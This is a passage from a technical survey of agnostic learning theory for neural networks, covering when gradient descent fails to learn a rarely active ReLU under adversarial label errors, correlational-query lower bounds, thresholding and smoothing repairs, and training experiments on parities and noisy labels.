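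For the same reason, the hard labels no longer rule out a running time polynomial in 1/ε. If v cannot be detected from the labels using polynomials of degree k, the labels' correlation with the rescaled neuron is at most about d^(−(k+1)/2). The neuron's advantage over the zero function is about the square of this, d^(−(k+1)). A learner has to detect that advantage only if ε is equally small, and a running time polynomial in 1/ε is then already d^(O(k)), which is as large as the lower bound requires.

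Without the rescaling, the comparison weights have length √d relative to the inputs, and the bounds in the wide-network theorem grow with d. Bounding the weights relative to the inputs is therefore essential, and so is a smooth activation. A ReLU keeps its kink at every scale, since dividing the inputs by √d only divides the output by √d. After rescaling, a ReLU with weights of length 1 has a mean squared output of 1/(2d). If the mean squared label is 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the ReLU's improvement on the zero function to √(2/d). A guarantee is therefore informative only if ε is of order 1/√d or less, and at that ε the wide-network theorem's bound of 2^(O(1/ε)) examples for ReLU targets is already exponential in √d.

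## Where gradient descent fails on one neuron, and what repairs it

On Gaussian inputs, gradient descent comes within a constant factor of the best ReLU's error (OPT) if that ReLU's bias is bounded in size. If the bias is strongly negative, gradient descent can turn the weights the wrong way. Guo and Vijayaraghavan (2025) proved in *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals* that no efficient correlational statistical query (CSQ) algorithm reaches error O(OPT) + ε for ReLUs with arbitrary bias. They also gave a statistical query (SQ) algorithm that does, which falls outside the CSQ model because it thresholds the labels.

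### A neuron that is almost always off

The neuron σ(v·x + b), with a unit weight vector v and a negative bias b, is active when v·x exceeds |b|. This happens with probability Φ(b), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The neuron is active on one input in 740 for b = −3 and one in 31,600 for b = −4.

For very negative b, the mean squared output is about 2Φ(b)/b², so the zero function has tiny risk. Learning helps only if OPT is much smaller still. Guo and Vijayaraghavan show that if the zero function's risk is above α·OPT + ε, then OPT is below 3Φ(b)/(αb²), so the adversary can introduce very little label error.

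It is still enough, because the loss grows with the square of a label error, while the error's effect on a correlation grows in proportion to its size. Many tiny errors therefore add almost nothing to the loss but together produce a large correlation.

### Wrong labels that outweigh the neuron

The example has a single input x, a standard Gaussian. For x ≥ 0 the label is the neuron's output σ(x + b). For x < 0 the neuron outputs 0, but the label is the small constant √(2·OPT), with OPT = Φ(b)/(100b²). The neuron is wrong on only half of the inputs, so its mean squared error is exactly OPT. The zero function's risk is more than 130 times OPT at b = −3 and more than 150 times OPT at b = −4.

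For Gaussian x, the average of x·f(x) equals the average slope of f, so the neuron contributes exactly Φ(b) to the correlation E[xy]. The wrong labels contribute −√(OPT/π).

| Contribution to E[xy] | b = −3 | b = −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 0.00135 | 0.000032 |
| Wrong labels | −0.00069 | −0.000079 |
| Sum | 0.00066 | −0.000048 |

The correlation changes sign near b = −3.5. Beyond that point, it implies that the label rises as x falls, even though the neuron explains more than 99% of the mean squared label.

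The paper says that these labels give a loss of exactly OPT, but it defines the loss with a factor of 1/2, so the loss is OPT/2. Wrong labels of 2√OPT would raise the loss to OPT and multiply the middle row by √2, to −0.00098 and −0.00011, without changing the signs of the sums.

### The same failure in many dimensions

Suppose gradient descent has already found the right length and bias and only the direction is wrong. Let w be the current unit vector, θ its angle to v, and u the unit vector perpendicular to w for which v = cos θ·w + sin θ·u. A step turns w towards v only if the negative gradient has a positive component along u. That component is proportional to

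E[y · 1{w·x ≥ |b|} · (u·x)].

The trained neuron's own output drops out, because w·x and u·x are independent.

In high dimension, a random start is almost perpendicular to v. At θ = 90°, u equals v, and the condition w·x ≥ |b| is independent of v·x. The component is then Φ(b) times the one-dimensional correlation between v·x and y. If the labels depend on v·x as in the example, the sums in the table apply directly. At b = −4, the first step turns w away from v, and the adversary can cause this without knowing w.

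At other angles, the neuron's pull is sin θ times the probability that both neurons are active. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the wrong labels can pull in the opposite direction with a strength of at most (OPT·Φ(b))^(1/2). Dividing both by Φ(b) turns the first into sin θ times the share of w's active inputs on which v is also active, and the second into 1/(10|b|), which is 0.025 for b = −4.

| Angle between w and v | Share of w's active inputs on which v is active | Neuron's pull | Largest opposing pull |
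|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.003% | 0.00003 | 0.025 |
| 60° | 1.5% | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| 45° | 8% | 0.058 | 0.025 |
| 30° | 26% | 0.13 | 0.025 |
| 10° | 71% | 0.12 | 0.025 |

Guo and Vijayaraghavan explain the small shares geometrically. Gaussian density falls so fast that most inputs with w·x ≥ |b| lie in a thin strip just beyond the boundary. In that strip, v is active only if u·x is above roughly |b|·tan(θ/2), which is 2.3 for b = −4 and θ = 60°. The neuron's signal therefore comes from the far end of the strip, and small wrong labels anywhere in the strip can cancel it.

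The neuron's pull remains stronger from somewhere between 60° and 45° down to about 1.5°, where the squared gap between the two neurons is about the size of OPT. So the difficulty is getting close to v. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved, in their 2026 work on learning a ReLU with queries, that plain projected gradient descent on the squared loss reaches O(OPT) from a close enough start. A start with sin(θ/2) at most 1/|b| is enough, because at least a fiftieth of the inputs that activate each neuron then also activate the other.

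### The bound for correlational algorithms

The lower bound applies to any algorithm that finds that starting point by correlational queries. Its proof uses Hermite polynomials, the standard orthogonal polynomials for Gaussian inputs, to split the neuron's output into components by degree. The more negative the bias b, the less of the output lies in the low-degree components. At b = −4, the components up to degree 3 account for less than 2% of the output's mean square.

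The proof constructs labels as follows:

1. Choose b so that the neuron's mean squared output is 3ε.
2. Remove its components up to degree t, with t as large as possible while the removed part has a mean square of at most ε/α.
3. Use what is left, as a function of v·x, as the label.

The neuron's risk on these labels is the mean square of the removed part, so OPT is at most ε/α, and a learner that guarantees α·OPT + ε has a risk of at most 2ε. The zero function's risk is larger, at least (3 − 1/α)ε, so the learner must achieve a lower risk than the zero function, which requires some information about v.

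As in the hardness proofs for OPT + ε, averages of y times a polynomial of degree t or less contain no such information. A CSQ algorithm then needs either exponentially many queries or answers as accurate as averages over about d^((t+1)/2) examples. As ε shrinks, b becomes more negative and t grows without bound, so no fixed power of d is enough.

The Hermite components determine the size of this effect at a given bias. The table uses a target factor of α = 10 and leaves out constants. Any learner that receives random labelled examples needs about d/Φ(b) of them. The last column gives the dimension above which the correlational bound exceeds d/Φ(b).

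| Bias b | Neuron is active on | Highest degree removed | Examples for a CSQ algorithm | Bound exceeds d/Φ(b) when d is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 input in 740 | 1 | d | never |
| −4 | 1 in 31,600 | 3 | d² | 32,000 |
| −5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 5 | d³ | 1,900 |
| −6 | 1 in a billion | 8 | d^4.5 | 370 |

For any fixed bias, the obstacle is therefore a fixed power of d. It becomes superpolynomial only for a sequence of neurons that activate more and more rarely and contribute less and less to the risk. This agrees with the earlier result of Awasthi and colleagues for bounded biases, in which the factor grows exponentially with |b|, according to Guo and Vijayaraghavan.

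### A starting direction from the large labels

Small wrong labels cause the damage, so the repair begins by ignoring small labels. Guo and Vijayaraghavan keep only the examples with |y| ≥ 1/|b| and compute the matrix

M = E[xxᵀ · 1{|y| ≥ 1/|b|}].

Its top eigenvector, the principal component of the inputs with large labels, is the starting direction. Three estimates show why it lies near v:

- Where the neuron is off, a label of size 1/|b| costs at least 1/b² in squared error. The adversary can afford such labels only on a share of inputs of order b²·OPT, which is at most of order Φ(b)/α. These add little to M in any direction.
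- Where the neuron is on, v·x is at least |b|. Each surviving example adds at least b² to M along v. The neuron's output passes the threshold on about a third of its active inputs at b = −4, and the adversary can afford to suppress only a small part of them.
- Perpendicular to v, the same examples add only about 1 each.

For b = −4 the comparison is between more than 16 and about 1. In general the cosine of the angle between the eigenvector and v is at least 1 − O(log(α)/α). (The paper's statement that the number of examples depends on d only logarithmically cannot be right, since the eigenvector lies in the span of the examples and a few random examples span almost none of v. The overall bound remains polynomial in d.)

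From this start, the algorithm runs projected gradient descent on the unit sphere with a reweighted update,

E[f(x) · y · x · 1{w·x ≥ c}], with f(x) = exp(ρ|b|(w·x) − ρ²b²/2),

and removes the component along w. Multiplying by f has the same effect as moving the centre of the Gaussian inputs a distance ρ|b| along w. With ρ = 0.5 the centre moves halfway to the neuron's boundary, and inputs well beyond the boundary, where v is more likely to be active, count for more. The cut-off c is 0.995|b| for the constants in the paper.

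The published proof that this descent converges has a gap. The proof requires only that the start have cosine 0.9 with v, and it bounds the pull of the wrong labels by an integral over w·x. For λ = 0.9, the lower limit of that integral should be (ρ + λ − ρλ²)|b| = 0.995|b|, but the proof uses (ρ + λ + ρλ²)|b| = 1.805|b|. With the correct limit, and with OPT as large as a non-trivial problem allows, the bound on the wrong labels' pull exceeds the neuron's pull by a factor that grows like e^(0.026b²). For very negative b, a start at a fixed angle is therefore not enough, and descent needs an angle of order 1/|b|. An efficient SQ algorithm still exists, because two later algorithms find a start that close to v and cover every biased ReLU.

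The complete procedure also handles the other biases. It keeps the zero function as a candidate, fits a linear function for large positive biases, and runs the gradient descent of Awasthi and colleagues for moderate ones. For strongly negative biases, it tries a grid of guesses for the length of v and the value of b. It returns the candidate with the lowest loss.

In the reweighted descent, f and the cut-off depend only on x, so each update is an average of y times a function of x, which is a correlational statistical query (CSQ). Computing the matrix M falls outside the CSQ model, because M depends on y through 1{|y| ≥ 1/|b|}, and no query of the form E[y·φ(x)] can capture that dependence.

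Thresholding counteracts the construction of the lower bound's hard labels, which hides v from low-degree correlations by subtracting a polynomial. With b = −4 and the components up to degree 3 removed, that polynomial has a root mean square of 0.00024, while the threshold is 0.25, so subtracting it hardly changes which labels are large.

### Smoothing the activation

Plain gradient descent gives every input with w·x ≥ |b| the same weight and ignores all the others. The neuron's influence on the gradient is greatest relative to that of the wrong labels when each input's weight is proportional to the probability that v is active, given w·x. *Robustly Learning Monotone Generalized Linear Models via Data Augmentation* (Zarifis, Wang and colleagues, 2025) obtains this weighting by adding noise to the inputs.

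The repair replaces each input x with ρx + √(1 − ρ²)·z, where z is fresh Gaussian noise, and keeps the label. This replaces the slope σ′(w·x) with its average over the noise in the component of the gradient perpendicular to w. For a ReLU, the slope is a step from 0 to 1, and averaging turns it into a gradual rise. If ρ = cos θ, this average equals the probability that v is active given w·x.

At b = −4 and θ = 60°, with the example's OPT, the ratio of the neuron's pull to the largest opposing pull is 0.53 for the plain gradient and 1.2 for the smoothed one. So labels that can stop plain descent at that angle cannot stop smoothed descent there.

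The learner does not know θ, so it starts with a ρ that is safe for its initial angle and moves ρ towards 1 on a fixed schedule, multiplying 1 − ρ by (255/256)² at each step. The proof shows by induction that ρ stays at or below cos θ until w is good enough. If the noise shrank too fast, the weights would concentrate on inputs where v is still mostly off, and if the noise shrank too slowly, the gradient would lose its signal before the error reached O(OPT).

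The last part of the argument needs a monotone activation. Descent stops making progress when sin θ times the root mean square of the smoothed slope falls to the order of √OPT. This controls the low-degree part of the remaining error, but it does not control the part of σ of degree above about 1/θ². If σ is a single Hermite polynomial of high degree, the uncontrolled part is all of σ. Zarifis and colleagues use staircase functions to approximate σ and prove that, for monotone σ and small θ, the high-degree part is no larger than the controlled part.

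The resulting risk is at most C·OPT + ε for every known monotone activation with slope at most L, where the constant C depends on neither L nor the bound W on the length of v. Reaching this risk takes about d(LW)²/ε + d/ε² examples. The theorem also covers monotone activations without a slope bound, including the step function of a halfspace, if their moment of order 2 + ζ is finite for some ζ > 0. Zarifis and colleagues show that some such condition is necessary even without label noise.

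In this algorithm too, every descent step is correlational, and the starting direction comes from thresholding the labels. The learner replaces y by 1 if y is at least some t and by 0 otherwise. Because σ is monotone, the inputs with σ(v·x) ≥ t form a halfspace, so the new labels are those of a halfspace with some flipped. For a suitable t, the flipped labels are few compared with the positive labels, which are themselves rare. An existing algorithm for halfspaces with adversarial noise then finds a direction within an angle of order 1/M, where M is the distance of the halfspace's boundary from the origin. For a ReLU with a very negative bias b, this angle is of order 1/|b|, which is the accuracy descent needs.

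Goel and colleagues also thresholded the labels in 2019, but got an error bound of only O(OPT^(2/3)) because they used the halfspace's direction as the final answer. Here thresholding only provides the starting point for gradient descent, and later steps use the full labels.

### Finding the direction without knowing the activation

If σ is unknown, the learner does not know its slope and cannot compute the weights for the smoothed gradient. One could estimate σ from the current weights, but Wang and colleagues point out that a good estimate of σ may not give a good estimate of its smoothed slope. Their August 2025 algorithm, which covers all monotone activations with bounded slope, avoids estimating σ during descent.

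For the current w, the algorithm cuts the range of w·x into thin bands. In each band j it computes the vector

gⱼ = E[y · x⊥ · 1{w·x in band j}],

where x⊥ is the part of x perpendicular to w. It then forms the matrix Σⱼ gⱼgⱼᵀ/pⱼ, where pⱼ is the probability of band j, and takes the top eigenvector as the direction of the update.

If the labels came from the neuron alone, symmetry would make every gⱼ a multiple of u, the direction in which w should turn. The multiples would vary between bands with the unknown slope, but an eigenvector of the matrix gives the line through u without requiring their sizes. With arbitrary labels, the matrix's value along u is at least of order sin²θ times the mean square of the smoothed slope, and its value in directions perpendicular to u is at most of order OPT. The eigenvector therefore stays close to the line until w is good enough.

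An eigenvector is determined only up to sign, so the algorithm picks u or −u at random at each step. A run needs only about log(1/ε) steps, so the probability that every pick is correct is a power of ε, and a number of runs polynomial in 1/ε is enough for one to succeed.

The algorithm uses about d² examples times a polynomial in 1/ε, L and W, compared with about d when the activation is known. The larger sample is enough to make the eigenvectors accurate for all directions w at once, including those the algorithm chose from the data.

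Each gⱼ is an average of y times a function of x, and the matrix is computed from those averages, so the spectral update needs only correlational queries. The starting point again comes from thresholded labels. Since σ is unknown, the right threshold is too, so the learner tries a grid of values spaced √ε apart. It can also compare the candidates at the end using correlational queries, because the term E[y²] is the same in every candidate's risk and cancels.

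| Algorithm | Start | Descent | Step outside the CSQ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and Vijayaraghavan, 2025 | principal component of inputs with large labels | reweighted, on the sphere | threshold \|y\| ≥ 1/\|b\| |
| Zarifis and colleagues, February 2025 | halfspace learner on 0/1 labels | gradient with smoothed activation | threshold y ≥ t |
| Wang and colleagues, August 2025 | the same, for many thresholds | top eigenvector over bands | threshold y ≥ t, for each t |

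(All three also clip very large labels, or may do so, to limit sampling error.)

### Activations that are not monotone

The activation σ need not be monotone if it has a strong low-degree component. *Sample and Computationally Efficient Robust Learning of Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Wang, Zarifis and colleagues, 2024) analyzes known activations by their information exponent k*, the lowest degree above 0 with a nonzero Hermite coefficient. The exponent is 1 for the ReLU and 2 for z² and |z|. With unit weight vectors and labels scaled so that σ has mean square 1, the paper's algorithm reaches O(OPT) + ε with about d^⌈k*/2⌉ + d/ε examples. This nearly matches the CSQ lower bound, which holds even without label noise.

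The algorithm averages the product of y and each Hermite polynomial of degree k* in x. It arranges these averages, which form a tensor with k* indices, into a roughly square matrix. The matrix's top singular vector gives a starting point close to v, even if the label errors don't look like random noise. Gradient descent from there, on a squared loss that keeps only the degree-k* component of σ, takes about log(1/ε) steps. The starting point alone would give an error of order √OPT.

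This algorithm uses only correlational queries and still achieves a constant factor. It does not contradict the lower bound, because the theorem assumes that the coefficient at degree k* is bounded away from zero. After scaling to mean square 1, the degree-1 coefficient of the ReLU is 0.71 at b = 0, 0.095 at b = −3 and 0.018 at b = −4. Label errors of size √OPT can hide any coefficient of that order, so an information exponent of 1 guarantees little when the coefficient is tiny.

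### Choosing which inputs to label

When a neuron is rarely active, learning it also takes many random examples. In 1,000 dimensions with b = −4, collecting 1,000 active examples takes about 32 million random ones. Diakonikolas and colleagues let the learner choose any input and ask for its label. For weight vectors of length at most 1, their algorithm reaches error O(OPT) + ε with d + min(1/p, 1/ε) queries, up to logarithmic factors, where p is the probability that the best neuron is active. In the example, d is 1,000 and 1/p is about 32,000.

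Once the learner has found a region where the neuron is active, it can keep querying labels there. It finds its starting point by thresholding the labels and running a halfspace learner that also uses queries. During gradient descent, it draws inputs only from the region where the current neuron w is active. If this region has probability p under the original distribution, the gradient under that distribution is at most of order p, so a learner would have to estimate it with extreme accuracy. Conditioning on the active region multiplies the gradient's length by 1/p and keeps the variance small.

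This is harder when the length and bias are unknown. Most proofs for one neuron measure progress by the distance between the trained and target weights, but for a rare neuron this distance is a poor guide to the error. Multiplying the whole neuron by 1 + |b|ξ changes its output about as much as turning v by an angle ξ, although the weights move |b| times as far. The algorithm therefore updates the direction separately and adjusts the length and bias only when the direction is accurate enough.

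Choosing between the final candidates by estimating their risks from random examples would take about 1/ε² labels. Instead, to compare two candidates h₁ and h₂, the algorithm draws inputs with probability proportional to (h₁(x) − h₂(x))², so it requests labels mostly where the candidates disagree.

The 1/p term is close to necessary. With clean labels, a learner could query far from the origin, where a ReLU is active in almost half of all directions. An adversary can block this by setting the labels of inputs unusually far from the origin to 0, which adds almost nothing to the average error because Gaussian inputs almost never lie there. The learner must then find the active region near the typical distance, where the ReLU is active in only about a fraction p of directions.

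### What the bound says about real training

Like the earlier correlational bounds, this one applies to gradient descent on the squared loss for any network architecture, provided that each gradient is averaged over many fresh examples and its errors behave like independent noise.

Training with reused or very small batches can escape the lower bound. The 2024 work on low-dimensional polynomials showed that after two steps on the same example, the update contains terms in y². On the lower bound's hard labels, with b = −4 and the components up to degree 3 removed, the matrix E[yxxᵀ] is zero, so it contains no information about v. But E[y²xxᵀ], divided by E[y²], is about 21 along v and 1 in every perpendicular direction, so an algorithm with access to y² can find v from second-degree averages. Abbe and colleagues proved in 2021 that SGD on a specially designed network can imitate any efficient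 learner if the gradients are precise enough relative to the batch size, and that with larger batches it is only as powerful as SQ algorithms.

Neither fact gives an O(OPT) guarantee for ordinary SGD on a biased ReLU. Squaring the labels reduces the influence of many tiny errors but increases the influence of a few very large ones, which an adversary can place on extreme inputs. A threshold limits the influence of both kinds of error.

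The lower bound does not cover training with the absolute error |f(x) − y|. The gradient of this loss contains the sign of f(x) − y, which is a threshold on the label at the current prediction, so training with it is an SQ method but not a CSQ method. It may still fail.

Guo and Vijayaraghavan call their strip argument strong evidence that any variant of gradient descent would fail, including variants outside the CSQ model. The argument concerns the direction of the average gradient at a given w, so it applies however the learner estimates that gradient. But it assumes that w is far from v and that the learner uses the squared-loss gradient without reweighting the inputs or transforming the labels. It also considers one step at a time, so it misses the y² terms that arise when two steps share an example. The projected descent analysed by Diakonikolas and colleagues succeeds with the ordinary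 squared-loss gradient when it starts within about 1/|b| of v.

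## Training experiments

A guarantee covers every distribution that meets its assumptions, while a training run tests only one. A run can show that a proof's constants are loose, or that gradient descent fails to find a good network when one exists. It cannot confirm a guarantee, because the worst-case labels may be very different from those in the experiment. Comparing a trained network's error with C·OPT also requires knowing OPT, which is unknown in most experiments.

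### A four-dimensional regression problem

Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested their 2018 theorems on synthetic data. They drew four Gaussian numbers, rescaled them to a vector x of length 1, and gave it the label

y = (sin 3x₁ + sin 3x₂ + sin 3x₃ − 2)² · cos 7x₄,

which ranges from about −25 to 25. They trained the hidden weights of two-layer and three-layer ReLU networks by SGD. For comparison they trained only the output layer, which is a kernel method with random features, and the linearised network behind the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Each method ran for 800 passes over the data, at several widths and training-set sizes, with the learning rate and weight decay that gave it the best test result.

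Training only the output layer did much worse than training the hidden layers, and linearised networks also did worse. Small networks trained directly did worse than wide ones. The proof for two-layer networks applies only where a network behaves like its linearisation, so it cannot explain a gap between them. The gap suggests that networks of practical size stop behaving like their linearisations during training.

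The labels contain no noise, and the target belongs to the three-layer comparison class, so OPT is 0 for that class. OPT is also 0 for sums of single neurons, because trigonometric identities turn the target into a sum of 25 sines and cosines of linear functions of x. But those neurons have weight vectors 7 to 9 times as long as the unit vectors in the two-layer theorem. Increasing the length from 1 to 9.2 multiplies the theorem's bound on the number of SGD steps for a cosine neuron by more than a billion.

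Allen-Zhu and colleagues chose the constants 3 and 7 to show the largest contrast between two and three layers. The experiment therefore shows that depth can help on a smooth target, but not how often it does. They also compared ordinary weight decay with the unusual penalty that their three-layer proof uses to spread the weights evenly across neurons. Weight decay gave about the same test error and spread the weights about as evenly.

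### A residual network against kernels

Allen-Zhu and Li ran a similar comparison in 2019 for targets of the form F(x) + α·G(F(x)). Each input was 30 random signs, and the target had 15 outputs. The base signal F was the products x₁x₂, x₃x₄ and so on. The correction added 0.3 times the product of the first four of these products to every output, with alternating signs.

The zero function has a total squared error of 16.35 on this target. A network that learns F perfectly and ignores the correction has an error of 15 × 0.3² = 1.35. When all layers were trained on 500 examples, or just the hidden layers on 1,000, the three-layer residual network was the only method to get below 1.35. Two- and three-layer fully connected networks and all the kernel methods stayed above it, even at the largest width that fitted on the graphics card.

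The correction is 0.3 times x₁x₂⋯x₈, a parity of eight inputs, and the network learns it by building on F. When Allen-Zhu and Li shrank F and kept the correction at 0.3, the network stopped learning the correction once F was about as small as the correction. Likewise, the theorem's error floor is useful only when the correction is small.

Allen-Zhu and Li also cite results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small real-world colour images in ten classes. As of 2019, a residual network labelled 96% of the test images correctly, compared with 85% for a random-feature kernel and 77% for an NTK. These results do not test any of the agnostic guarantees, because nobody knows the lowest error that the small, smooth networks in the comparison classes could reach on these images.

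### Good networks that SGD does not find

Allen-Zhu and Li describe a run in which SGD fails to find a good network, although one exists. The label is the product of six hidden inputs out of d, scaled to ±1, so the zero function has a mean squared error of 1. They built good networks by training 200 neurons on the six relevant inputs alone, then adding zero weights for the others. One such network has an error of at most 0.011 for any d.

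SGD on two-layer networks, starting from random weights, did not come close to this. The best test error was 0.69 with d = 40 and 5,000 examples, and 0.98 with d = 100 and 50,000 examples. The search covered learning rates, weight decay and widths of up to 100,000 neurons for d = 40 and 50,000 for d = 100. A few dozen examples contain enough information to identify the right six inputs out of 40, so the training set had more than enough. SGD's error was at least 60 times that of a network the same architecture can represent.

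Networks can learn parities of fewer inputs. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on products of k = 2, 3 or 4 hidden inputs out of n = 10, 20 or 30, with fresh examples at every step. They tried fifteen network configurations, from 1,000 ReLU neurons down to a single neuron with a sine activation, with batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. In every combination, at least a fifth of the runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps with a suitable learning rate. Transformers also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16.

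In most of these runs the error stays near 50% for a long time and then drops suddenly. During the plateau, the weights on the relevant inputs slowly grow until they exceed all the others. Barak and colleagues give two reasons to think that SGD is not searching at random:

- In a million repeated runs, none succeeded much earlier than usual, although random search would sometimes be lucky.
- Networks with up to three million neurons did not learn proportionally faster. Extra width mainly prevented unusually slow runs.

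The number of steps grew like a power of n, with an exponent roughly proportional to k, but the exponent rose for larger n. Small instances are therefore a poor basis for predicting how many steps large ones need.

In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) give one theoretical explanation for such plateaus. They studied tree tensor networks, which combine inputs through a tree of multilinear maps and can represent parities, and proved that every local minimum with the smallest possible weights is a global one. However, the loss for a parity of n inputs has a saddle point so flat that moving a small distance r away lowers the loss by at most about r^(n/2). With n = 20 and r = 0.1, this bound is about 10⁻¹⁰. It is not known whether the same geometry slows ReLU networks.

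With a fixed training set, Barak and colleagues saw a further delay, known as grokking, in which the network fit the training labels long before it could predict new ones. Stronger weight decay let it generalise from fewer examples, but too much prevented it from training. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) proposes a way to shorten the delay between fitting and generalising, and compares optimisers on parities of 2 inputs out of 400, 3 out of 100 and 4 out of 50, which have between 80,000 and 230,000 possible answers.

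Two papers from May 2026 keep the parity labels but change the input distribution. In *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations*, successive inputs follow a random walk. A four-layer network trained on one example at a time with the squared loss learned a parity of 5 inputs out of 50. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* uses labels that are the product of three hidden signs. The network sees only d observed inputs, and a parameter δ controls how they are linked to the signs. At d = 300, the number of examples needed to bring the error below 5% rose as δ approached 1/2. How long gradient descent stalls on a parity therefore depends heavily on the input distribution, and the proofs also make their assumptions about that distribution.

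### Random label flips

All the parities above have OPT = 0. Flipping each label independently with probability p raises OPT, the lowest possible error rate, to exactly p, so the experimenter doesn't have to estimate it. Barak and colleagues trained networks on these noisy labels, and the networks still reached better-than-chance accuracy, and sometimes 100% on clean labels. With a constant learning rate, some runs never settled on a perfect solution.

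Flipping each label with probability p multiplies the average of y·f(x), for any function f, by 1 − 2p. The published formula is half this, which cannot be right because it would halve the average even when p = 0. Estimating the smaller average with the same relative accuracy takes 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many examples, or four times as many when a quarter of the labels are wrong. These runs also show that the networks were not in effect solving linear equations, a method that learns noiseless parities but fails when some labels are wrong. Random flips are still a mild test because they don't push the weights in any consistent direction.

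### Error plotted against OPT

Frei and colleagues ran the most direct test of an agnostic guarantee in their 2021 work on networks of any width. They varied how many labels were wrong, calculated the best halfspace's error (OPT), and plotted the trained network's accuracy against it. The data were the two Gaussian clusters described earlier, without the points within 0.5 of the vertical axis. The wrong labels were in a band around that axis, and widening the band raised OPT.

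Frei and colleagues trained a network of 1,000 leaky ReLU neurons without biases on 20,000 examples, using each example once. They measured its error on validation data every 100 steps and kept the version with the lowest error, because the theorem covers only the best step. They repeated each setting ten times.

A tilted boundary does slightly better than the sign of x₁, which they took to be the best halfspace by symmetry. Tilting changes the prediction only for points in two wedges next to the vertical axis. Most of those points lie in the band, where the labels are wrong, so tilting corrects more mistakes than it causes. The table includes the error of the best tilted halfspace, computed numerically.

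| Error of sign(x₁) | Inputs in the band | Best halfspace through the origin | Best classifier of any kind | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% | about 10% |
| 25% | 17% | 24% | 8.3% | about 25% |
| 30% | 22% | 28% | 7.8% | about 30% |
| 40% | 33% | 37% | 6.7% | slightly below 40% |

Frei and colleagues report that the network slightly outperforms the best linear classifier once OPT is above 30%. Some or all of that advantage may come from comparing the network with sign(x₁). The network's error is within about a tenth of the best halfspace's in every row. The theorem's bound for this network is at least 40·OPT, which exceeds 100% throughout the table, so the constant is very loose on this distribution.

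The design cannot show how the error scales when OPT is small, because the random label flips outside the band keep OPT at 10% or more. Bounds of order OPT and √OPT differ by the largest factor when OPT is much smaller than that. The inputs are also two-dimensional and leave a gap around the boundary, which makes the problem easier.

Frei and colleagues found that using tanh activations, raising or lowering the learning rate tenfold, or changing the size of the initial weights made little difference to the error. But a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons came close to the best classifier of any kind. So did the original network when they also trained its biases and output weights, but only from larger initial weights. With very small initial weights, it again learned a straight boundary.

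The original network without biases clearly beat every halfspace on another distribution, where the inputs come from a single Gaussian and the label is −1 in a wedge around the upward vertical direction. When the wedge covers a quarter of the plane, the best halfspace through the origin misclassifies 25% of inputs, and a curved boundary can classify all of them correctly. The best halfspace's error is therefore an upper limit on SGD's error, which sometimes matches it and sometimes falls below it, depending on the data.

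### Estimating OPT

The tilted halfspace shows how easily one can misjudge OPT even in two dimensions. The error of any member of the comparison class on fresh data gives an upper bound on OPT, but it is hard to prove that no other member does better. One can compute the minimum for classes that are linear in their parameters, such as polynomials, but for a single neuron or halfspace the grid search described earlier is feasible only in two or three dimensions.

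Using an upper bound in place of OPT makes training look closer to optimal than it is. Suppose the true OPT is 0.01, the best network anyone has found has risk 0.05, and the trained network has risk 0.06. The trained network's risk then appears to be 1.2 times OPT when it is actually 6 times OPT. The bound is likely to be loose for the small networks used as comparison classes in the theory of wide networks, because small networks are hard to train directly.

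When labels come from a known noisy teacher, OPT is known because it equals the variance of the noise. But gradient descent on one neuron is already guaranteed to reach OPT + ε in this setting, so these experiments do not test the effect of adversarial labels.

Neither regression experiment above varies OPT. A new experiment could do so by starting from a known ReLU on Gaussian inputs and adding label errors that pull the weights in a consistent direction, such as the small constant labels on the inactive side of a ReLU with a strongly negative bias. Training would be repeated as OPT falls from 0.1 to 0.00001, and risk plotted against OPT on logarithmic axes. Under a constant-factor guarantee, the slope should be at least 1, so the risk would fall at least 10,000-fold over that range, whereas under a square-root guarantee it could fall by as little as 100-fold. Each run uses one choice of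 label errors, so the largest observed ratio of risk to OPT is only a lower limit on the worst-case factor.
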